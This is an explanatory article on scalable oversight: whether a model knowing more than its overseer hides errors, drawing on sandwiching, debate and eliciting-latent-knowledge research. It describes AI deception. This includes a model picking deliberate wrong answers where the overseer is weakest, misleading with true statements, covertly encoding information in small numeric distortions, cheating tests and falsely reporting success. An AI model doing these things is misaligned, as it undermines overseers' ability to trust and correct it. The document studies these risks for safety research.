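# Does broad factual knowledge make a model's misbehavior harder to detect?

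## What it means for a model to know more than its overseer

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by training on very large collections of text. In training it picks up far more facts, across law, medicine, history and many other fields, than any one person knows. People still have to decide whether its answers are good enough to use, and some AI safety researchers worry that wrong or dishonest answers will get past checkers who know less than the model does. But a model that knows more should also make fewer mistakes, which is a reason to expect fewer wrong answers to get past them.

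Suppose a man without legal training is about to bring a car-accident case in US federal court. A witness told an insurance investigator that the light was red, but he expects her to testify that it was green. He asks a model whether the jury may treat her earlier statement as proof that the light was red. The model says no. It says a witness's earlier, contradictory statement counts as proof only if she made it under penalty of perjury, at a trial, hearing or other proceeding or in a deposition. Her statement to the investigator doesn't qualify, so the jury may use it only to doubt her credibility, which lawyers call impeachment.

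This was correct until December 1, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court's (2026) removal of the perjury requirement from Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect. The earlier statement can now serve as proof if the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about it, although a judge may still exclude it as prejudicial or confusing. The change applies to every case begun on or after December 1, and to older cases where applying it is just and practicable.

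Nothing in the answer would alert the man. The writing is clear, the rule was law until days ago, and the conclusion follows from the rule. He is missing one fact, which is that the rule has been amended. He also may not fully understand the distinction between proof and impeachment, which the answer depends on. The advisory committee behind the amendment called the jury instruction on that distinction confusing, and counted it a major advantage that judges would no longer have to give it.

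Many people are in roughly his position. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people that the British law-reform charity JUSTICE and a partner conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had consulted an AI chatbot about it.

The man is the *overseer* of the answer, the person or model that must decide whether another model's output is acceptable. (Many researchers say *judge*.) He is also a *non-expert*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses that word for people who understand a task and try in good faith to do it well, but who lack some crucial skill or knowledge and so cannot reliably do it, or supervise a model doing it, without help. The worry about factual knowledge concerns only missing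 knowledge, not missing skills. The *knowledge gap* is the set of facts relevant to the output that the model has and the overseer lacks.

That last definition is narrower than it looks. If the model learned the old rule but not the amendment, the amendment is not part of the gap, because neither the model nor the man knows about it. He would be just as likely to miss the error if the model knew no law except the old Rule 801, because his own ignorance is enough to let it through. The model's wide knowledge may also make the error harder to catch, perhaps by earning his trust on the other rules it gets right, but much of the evidence does not separate this effect from the effect of his ignorance.

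### Knowledge, skill, persuasion and access

Three other advantages that a model can have over its overseer are easy to mistake for factual knowledge. One is reasoning skill, the ability to get from the facts to a conclusion. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of facts without this skill. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year, could complete the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations (parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on) but failed to apply the rule, completing (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. In the hearsay example, the reasoning is sound but the rule is out of date. A non-lawyer has some chance of finding a bad step in an argument because the steps are on the page, but the missing amendment does not appear there.

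Persuasive skill is the ability to get an answer accepted, whether or not it is right. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's, while those who knew the source were about equally willing to act on either. The researchers suggest that the model's more complex wording may be one reason. Willingness to act measures how appealing advice is, and wrong advice can be appealing, so a model could score higher on this measure without learning any new facts.

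A model can also know more than its overseer because it has access to information he lacks. Suppose the model has read the transcript of the witness's deposition and the man has not. Anyone can close that gap by giving him the transcript and an afternoon to read it. Background knowledge is harder to hand over. The text of Rule 801 is public and he could look it up, but he would first have to suspect that the rule had changed, and then recognise which online copy was current.

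Factual knowledge, reasoning and writing ability tend to improve together from one generation of models to the next, so comparing a large model with a small one doesn't show which of them caused a difference in the results.

### Honest errors, fabrications and deceptions

*Misbehavior* here means any output that fails the overseer's aims, whatever the cause. The stale answer could have had more than one cause, and the cause affects what an overseer would need in order to notice it.

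The simplest case is honest error, in which the model represents the old rule as current law and reports it. Questioning the model about its sincerity would not reveal the error, since its answer matches its internal representation. To catch it, the overseer needs to know the current rule or have a source that states it.

A fabrication is content the model makes up when it has no fact to draw on, such as a nonexistent court decision cited in support of the old rule. The man can search a database for the name of a case without understanding the law of evidence, and if the case is missing, he has good reason to distrust the rest. He has much less to search for when a fabrication includes no name or number, as in "courts have generally held...".

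*Deception* is output that contradicts what the model internally represents as true and that leads the overseer to a false belief. The model might represent the new rule as being in force and still state the old one, because the man had made clear that he hoped to keep the statement out and training had rewarded agreeable answers. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by its effects rather than by intention. In its account, the model sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the model's own and acts reasonably on it. The action must also benefit the model, or be able to. The paper excludes hallucination on the grounds that the model gains nothing by it and that it reflects a lack of capability. The benefit condition is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer on hearsay, where it is unclear what the model stands to gain, and the definition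 at the start of this paragraph omits it.

An overseer who knows about the amendment will reject the answer in all of these cases, but he cannot tell from the amendment alone whether the model deceived him. He also needs evidence of what the model represented as true, either from its internal activations or from its answers to the same question in a setting where it has no reason to distort them. The same evidence could in principle help an overseer who does *not* know about the amendment, because a model that withholds the right answer might be made to reveal it, though no such method can recover a fact that the model never learned.

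### Oversight and how to score it

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects. A wrong output that the overseer accepts is a *false acceptance*, which many papers call a false positive. An overseer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, so the catch rate means little without the share of right outputs that the overseer also rejects.

Bowman and colleagues reproduce in full one case in which a participant accepted a model's false claim. The participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The model said in one conversation that democratic leadership had, and in another that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian. In a separate conversation, the model had also said that leaderless groups produced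 the least. This contradicted its claim about authoritarian leadership, and the participant could have noticed that without knowing any psychology.

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable model. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim as supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. In debate, one proposed method, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021 as a way to test such methods while experts can still grade the outcome. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than the non-experts who supervise it but worse than the experts who check the final result.

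The need for such methods comes partly from the way developers already train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. The raters are overseers, and their mistakes affect what the model learns. If they prefer a concise account of the old Rule 801 to a correct but more detailed account of the new one, training favours the concise one, and the reward model applies that preference to questions that no one rated.

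### MMLU and QuALITY

Two sets of questions recur in the experiments, and each creates a different kind of knowledge gap between model and overseer. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. One law question asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages from a property owner after he ignores a no-trespassing sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. More than one answer sounds sensible to someone who has never studied law.

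Unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 34.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using top exam-takers' scores where available and educated guesses elsewhere. But non-experts vary a good deal. The four participants whose MMLU results Bowman and colleagues reported averaged 57% unaided. MMLU is also not a pure test of facts, since many of its mathematics and physics questions depend mainly on calculation.

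Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a reading test, by hiring writers to compose questions on texts of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them old science-fiction stories. They kept 6,737 questions. One is about what a character named Russell fears most. Even a well-educated person would need the story to know that the right choice is being lost and alone. New readers with the full text and no time limit answered 93.5% of the questions correctly by majority vote. Other people had only 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and on half the questions most of them answered wrong.

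Experimenters turn this into an oversight problem by hiding the story from the judge, or by allowing too little time to read it, while the model keeps the whole text. Researchers like this gap in access because it is clean and easy to control. But a judge who can check a quotation against the story can test a claim directly, and the man with the hearsay question had no such passage to check. Results on QuALITY therefore apply to background knowledge by analogy, and the analogy is weakest where the judge can verify quotations.

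### How large the gap is, and what to ask about it

Current models know a great deal, but they have gaps. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests factual recall in business, health, law and other fields with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals to guess. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Factual knowledge and readiness to admit ignorance are evidently separate traits, and an overseer has reason to care about both.

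The 198 graduate-level science questions in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* allow a better comparison with people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% by October 2026. Experts with doctorates scored 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. The human scores are for the larger set of questions from which the 198 were selected, and the questions require reasoning as well as facts, so the 62-point gap between the model and the non-experts doesn't measure factual knowledge alone. The gap is still evidence against the idea that an overseer with a search engine can simply look things up.

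Broad knowledge could make misbehavior harder to detect in two senses. The overseer might be less likely to reject any given wrong answer, or might accept more wrong answers in total. If a model gives *N* answers, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the overseer rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones, then the overseer accepts *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong answers. Wider knowledge should lower *e* whatever it does to *c*, so the total can fall even if each error is harder to catch. In many experiments, the researchers set *e* themselves, often at half. These experiments can measure *c* well, but they hold fixed the quantity that wider knowledge is most likely to improve.

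## Why wider knowledge might hide misbehavior, and why it might expose it

A reader with enough skill and patience can find a bad line in a proof without looking anything up, because each line has to follow from the lines before it. A recalled fact, such as the old hearsay rule, comes with no steps to check. If the man asks why the witness must have made her earlier statement under penalty of perjury, the model can explain the reasoning behind the old requirement, and its explanation will sound as good as it did before the rule was amended.

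Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* distinguishes knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning and generalising from data. Debate is a way to verify step-by-step reasoning, but a model learns most of what it knows about law and medicine from text, and a judge cannot retrace that learning.

An overseer who knows which outside record to trust can check a fact against it. But each fact needs its own lookup, so an answer with more facts takes longer to check.

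### True statements around a false one

A well-informed model can surround a false statement with many true ones. Suppose an overseer has time to look up three claims, picked at random from an answer that contains one false claim. He finds the false one 60% of the time if the answer has five claims, but only 10% of the time if it has thirty. If he misses it, he has confirmed three true claims and has more reason than before to trust the false one.

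A sensible overseer would check the claims that the conclusion depends on rather than pick claims at random, but in an unfamiliar field he may not know which claims it depends on.

A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models distort facts to suit a goal, draws on older research into how emphasis, the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect people's judgments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for conspiracy theories after being instructed to use only true statements. It still raised belief in them 64% as much as the standard model did, and 57% as much as a jailbroken model (one with its safeguards disabled). An overseer who checked its statements one by one would have found few false ones.

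The restriction did weaken the model, so checking individual facts has some value. A model must know some true facts to mislead people this way. But the comparison varied only what the model could say while its knowledge stayed the same, so the result does not show that knowing more facts makes a model better at misleading people.

### Errors that survive review

Reviewers catch some kinds of errors and miss others, so the errors that remain after review are mostly of the kinds they miss. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) apply this to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to spot than errors in human research, even if no model is trying to sabotage the work. They are mainly concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which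 human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model tells us about another.

Of their five reasons, optimisation pressure is the closest to the hearsay example. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes exactly the 74 errors they catch, 26 remain, 18 of them subtle. The same reviewers will catch only about 35% of those, even though no error has become subtler. Fewer errors still get past them, about 17 instead of 26. The outcome is worse if training replaces obvious errors with subtle ones instead of right answers.

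Models may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, a model might save a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

Models that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of their papers that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. Models also produce so much research that reviewers may miss the connections between papers. Research on systems more capable than people may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

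Only the last reason is directly about what a model understands and its overseer does not. Optimisation pressure would affect even a model that knew very little, and correlated errors come from shared training. Bowkis and colleagues also present an argument rather than an experiment. They cite figures developers published earlier in 2026 showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But they add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

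### Obfuscated arguments

An argument can contain an error that nobody can find, not even the model that made it. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often construct such an argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, but it has so many steps that neither can say where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

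They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. This is a slightly tightened version of their example. A standard test shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Any non-prime number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater picks a number X below the square root and claims that there is no prime factor up to X and none between X and the square root. One of these claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know which side of X the factor is on, and a debater who could reliably answer that for any X could find the factor itself. Much of modern encryption depends on finding such factors being infeasible.

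Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that checking a proof of primality is much easier than finding factors. They worry more about physics questions, where the dishonest debater can choose a subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, he has probably made several false assumptions, but he doesn't know which ones are false.

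An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments for comparison. Each had around 30 steps, with less than half of the argument written down, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

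A knowledge gap does not create this problem, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, but it does make honest experts harder to tell apart from dishonest ones. A trial lawyer who has seen hundreds of similar rulings may be rightly confident that a judge will exclude a statement. To justify this to a layperson in steps he can verify, she may need a very long argument that looks nothing like her actual reasons, and she may not be able to find the mistakes in it herself.

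### Eliciting latent knowledge

Sometimes the model knows what is wrong, and the difficulty is getting it to say so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that operates a vault containing a diamond. The owner can see inside the vault only through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the camera's view with a picture of the diamond while a thief takes the real one. The system must in some sense represent the tampering in order to predict that footage.

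The obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, in simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different ways of answering would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents as true about the room. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers are identical in the simple cases because people are right about those. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabelled some of the training cases, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

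The same thing could happen with the hearsay question. If the people rating answers know only the old Rule 801, a human simulator will state the old rule, even if the model has learned the new one.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. In one of their examples, a model learns to predict whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of the code's correctness. These predictions differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, their theorem implies that every model that does as well as possible on the training objective in all circumstances simulates the engineer.

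The theorem does not establish how likely a model is to become a simulator when the labels are right. It covers only training that has no other way of favouring honest models over equally capable dishonest ones, so it does not rule out methods that read a model's internal states. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model describe the world with the same set of variables, which may not hold for a model with very different concepts.

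Of the arguments that knowledge hides misbehavior, this one depends most on knowledge itself. A direct translator, which reports what the model knows, and a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, give different answers only where people would be wrong and the model knows better. Each fact that the model learns and its overseers don't adds another question on which a simulator would mislead them. But the model also contains the right answer to that question.

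### Fewer errors, and more ways to catch them

A model that has learned about the amendment and answers honestly will give the man the right rule, so it doesn't matter how bad he is at catching errors. This is the simplest reason to think wider knowledge helps.

Wider knowledge also gives an overseer more to ask about. To go unnoticed, a false statement of Rule 801 has to be consistent with what the model says about the rule's text, its last amendment and recent cases. The man can compare those answers without knowing any law, just as Bowman and colleagues' participant could have noticed that the model contradicted itself about leadership styles. Barnes and Christiano built a version of this into debate, called cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and its opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.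 A dishonest debater must then either commit to every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

Cross-examination works better against deception and fabrication than against honest error. A model that never learned that a rule was amended will describe the old rule consistently, however often it is questioned. But wide knowledge may also help a deceptive model keep its answers consistent.

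A second knowledgeable model could also look for mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One model writes the code, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. Their argument narrows to a library the function calls, and then to whether the version in use matches the documentation. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code. In the hearsay case, a second model would only have to point the man to the amended rule. It could not do so if it had learned from the same out-of-date text as the first, which is Bowkis and colleagues' point about correlated errors.

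The second model may also face an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is hard to find. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the second model assigns a probability to each step instead of having to find the flaw. The model making the argument must then identify a step where that probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can find a mistake, the model making the argument loses.

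*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows when random checking is enough. For example, a claim might count as true if most papers in a field support it, and a model might say that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the model is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks one paper at random from the supposed two thirds then has at least a 1 in 4 chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding one that doesn't support the claim. Ten independent picks would expose the model about 94% of the time. But if the model says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, being wrong about just one of them could overturn the majority, and the critic may have to check all 50.

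Li and colleagues therefore let the critic win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, so some correct arguments lose. Many factual answers are this sensitive, including the one about hearsay, where changing one fact reverses the conclusion. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgements as a black box.

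An overseer who looks only for wrong verdicts can also miss some misbehavior. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater that slightly distorts each number it reports, in a direction that depends on some matter unrelated to the question. The distortions are too small to affect who wins, but over many rounds the transcript can reveal a good deal about the unrelated matter.

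### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier tests the claims of a much more powerful prover by asking questions and checking the replies. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning can give a person good reason to accept a model's answer.

The paper's main example is a conference schedule that, according to a model, has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement for the schedule, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. She then picks a requirement at random and uses the original records to check whether the schedule meets it. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding a broken requirement, however capable the model is.

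The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay the same throughout the review. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again. The chance that a false claim passes a check must have a known upper limit, *q*. The person must carry out each check correctly with a known minimum probability, *c*, and have time for enough checks. These conditions protect her against false claims even if the model is dishonest. For her to accept true claims reliably, the model must also answer her questions adequately.

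A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For a schedule with 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99. If the organiser carries out 90% of her checks correctly, *c* is 0.9 and the probability is at most 0.991. She then needs 332 consecutive passes to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a budget of 20 checks. If each check exposed a false claim half the time, six passes would be enough.

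The man with the hearsay question cannot use this method as it stands. The current text of the rule would settle whether his claim is true, but he has no complete list of things to check, so he can't put a number on *q*. A good list would include whether the rule had changed, and if he had thought to check that, he would hardly need the other items. Zhang and colleagues also note that checking an answer against a source does not show that the source is correct.

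They have not yet tested the method on people, but they ran simulations in which one model questioned another without following the formal protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of them. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

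In other runs, Sonnet tried to answer correctly. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without a change of answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims. This fits the worry about knowledge gaps, but harder questions also require more reasoning. When a stronger pair worked on the same questions, with GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro verifying, the verifier accepted 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones.

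### Counting the errors that get through

Wider knowledge can make a model's errors harder to catch and still reduce the number an overseer misses. Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong, and an overseer catches 60% of those errors and accepts the other 10. Model B knows more and gets only 5 wrong, but its errors are on obscure points, so the overseer catches just 20% of them and accepts 4. Even if he caught none of B's errors, he would accept only 5, half as many as he accepts from A.

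Suppose B also deliberately gives wrong answers to 20 of the 95 questions it could have answered correctly, and picks questions on which the overseer catches only 5% of errors. He catches one of the 20 and accepts 19. Including the 4 honest errors, he accepts 23 wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Model B, honest errors only | 5 | 1 | 4 |
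| Model B, with 20 deliberate errors | 25 | 2 | 23 |

Model A and the dishonest version of model B give the same number of wrong answers, but the overseer accepts more than twice as many from B because of which questions B chooses to answer wrongly. If B had picked the 20 questions at random, he might have caught 60% of the deliberate errors, the same share he catches of A's errors, and accepted 8 of them instead of 19. When B chooses well, it needs only seven deliberate errors to get more wrong answers past him than A does.

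Learning more facts reduces a model's honest errors, because it makes them when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't reduce deliberate errors, and may give a dishonest model more chances to make them, since a model must know the right answer to choose a wrong one. To deceive an overseer, the model must also be able to guess what the overseer doesn't know. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on its training, not on these abilities.

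The overseer would have trouble telling the two versions of B apart, because he catches one error from the honest version and two from the dishonest one. He catches 15 from A, so he would probably trust either version of B more than A.

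## Experiments in which non-experts question a model that knows more

The overseer who checked models A and B was hypothetical, as were his catch rates. Researchers have measured actual catch rates by giving people questions they can't answer unaided and letting them consult a model that knows more. Most of this work builds on Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching design.

### How sandwiching works

Sandwiching places a model between the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who grade the result. Bowman and colleagues describe the model as having most of the knowledge or skill the task needs, but say people can't yet rely on it to use that knowledge or skill properly.

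Cotra's example is medical advice from a model like GPT-3, which had memorised far more medical research than any one doctor, along with a good deal that was outdated, debunked or made up on social media. People without medical training try to get it to give only sound advice. They can prompt it in different ways, train it further, or accept only answers that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence, but they cannot consult a doctor or a medical textbook. They stop when they are convinced that the advice is good. Doctors then review it and compare it with the advice of a model that doctors supervised. If the non-experts were wrong to be convinced, the researchers change the method and try again.

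The doctors are consulted only at the end because overseers of future models may have no such experts to ask. If a model knows more than every expert, nobody can correct its overseers partway through. The researchers still need the doctors' verdict to distinguish a method that works from one that merely convinces the people using it. They hope to find methods that people can trust on the first attempt, when no one can check the result.

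In sandwiching experiments, researchers create the knowledge gap by choosing non-experts who know less than the model. They don't usually vary how much the model knows. A single experiment can therefore show how many errors a poorly informed overseer misses, but not whether the overseer would miss more if the model knew more.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current models. Five people answered MMLU questions. Five others answered QuALITY questions about stories that would take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with only five minutes for each story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 without it.

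| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best setup | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (MMLU, estimated) or readers with no time limit (QuALITY) | 90% | 93.5% |

In its best setup, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times for each question, and the researchers used the version that a reward model scored highest. When they simply asked the model for an answer, it got 57% on MMLU and 59% on QuALITY.

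People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best setup and much higher than they did alone. They still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, and they were often sure of their wrong answers. With the model, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The researchers also combined the participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the vote's 22 wrong answers therefore had the maximum confidence.

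Participants learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. This was sensible with a model that was bad at arithmetic, but it meant that they relied on the model most where they were least able to check it. In one question, the participant had to name the kind of restriction in a deed that limited future owners of farmland to single-family houses on plots of at least two acres. They asked the model to define the answer choices, learned that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something, and correctly chose that. Anyone could follow the step from the definition to the answer, but if the model had got the definition wrong, the same method would have led to a wrong answer.

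On QuALITY, participants could ask the model for a quotation and then search the story for it. The model's help raised their scores by 28 points, compared with 18 on MMLU. Checking quotations may explain some of the difference, though the time limit also lowered the scores people got without the model.

These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues started with five, but in each group one person did far better unaided than the rest and beat the model, scoring 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY. They excluded both because a sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model or can do less. They thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though they couldn't rule out cheating. The researchers acknowledge that excluding these two people makes it harder to see cases in which the model's help does no good.

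Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. This feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the assisted questions to the second.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

People can outperform a model without being good at judging its answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' experiment and found that more questioning was associated with worse performance on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern did not appear on QuALITY.

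Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered MMLU questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. They couldn't have done this on QuALITY because they hadn't read the stories. The evidence is indirect, though. People probably ask the model more about harder questions, and they would get more of those wrong however well they questioned it.

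A rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU, in which case participants corrected the model only on questions they could have answered without it. Suppose they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options. They would score about 57% alone, as they did. Now suppose they accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, the same as its score when the researchers simply asked it for an answer. They would then score about 75%, which also matches the result.

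If the model were right 95% of the time, the same people would score about 97%, adding 2 points to its score instead of 18. Even this small gain assumes the model's errors are spread evenly across things people know and things they don't. A model with broad knowledge has probably learned most of what ordinary people know, so its remaining errors will tend to be about things they don't know. People who follow this strategy will catch very few of those errors.

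Greater knowledge could lower the catch rate in this way without making any error more convincing. Recchia and colleagues similarly warn that the advantage people had in the 2022 experiment will shrink as models learn more. But the number of wrong answers that people accept would also fall, from about 25 in 100 to 3 in this example.

### Law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on subjects that few participants would know anything about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Each question had two possible answers.

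In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They could chat with GPT-3.5 but couldn't search the web. The researchers had already put every question to the model, and they gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it hadn't. Participants got 55% right before chatting with the model, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 71% right with its help. They would have got 75% right if they had accepted the answers it gave the researchers.

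The model had answered 192 of these questions wrongly, one for each participant, and participants got 72 of them (38%) right. But their overall score implies that they also got wrong roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly. They scored lower than the model because these mistakes outnumbered the model errors they caught.

The 38% overstates how often careful questioning caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but argued for the right one when the participant asked. In another 12, the participant had misclicked, already knew the answer, looked it up against the rules, or learned nothing useful from the chat. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or put the answer together from several of its replies. Careful questioning therefore caught about one in five of the model's errors.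 Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that lies competently or has consistent false beliefs.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that when an AI system was better than people at a task, people working with the system usually did worse than the system alone.

Half of the participants in Study 1 also read two arguments before they started chatting, one for each answer, both written by the model. This is close to a single round of debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the study found no clear overall benefit. An exploratory analysis, which needs replication, found that they did better than the others on questions the model itself got wrong. But they were also less inclined to follow the model in general, which is a disadvantage when it is right three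 times out of four, and their probability estimates were somewhat less accurate overall.

### Twenty minutes of web research

People in Study 1 had nothing to check the model against and spent only about seven minutes on each question. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in the UK much better conditions. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and was paid $17.50 a question. They gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using any other AI. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

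Half of the group also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. The first item on the list was to look up what each of those words meant.

The lists didn't help. People who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer. This may be because a model that can't identify its own mistakes is unlikely to help others find them.

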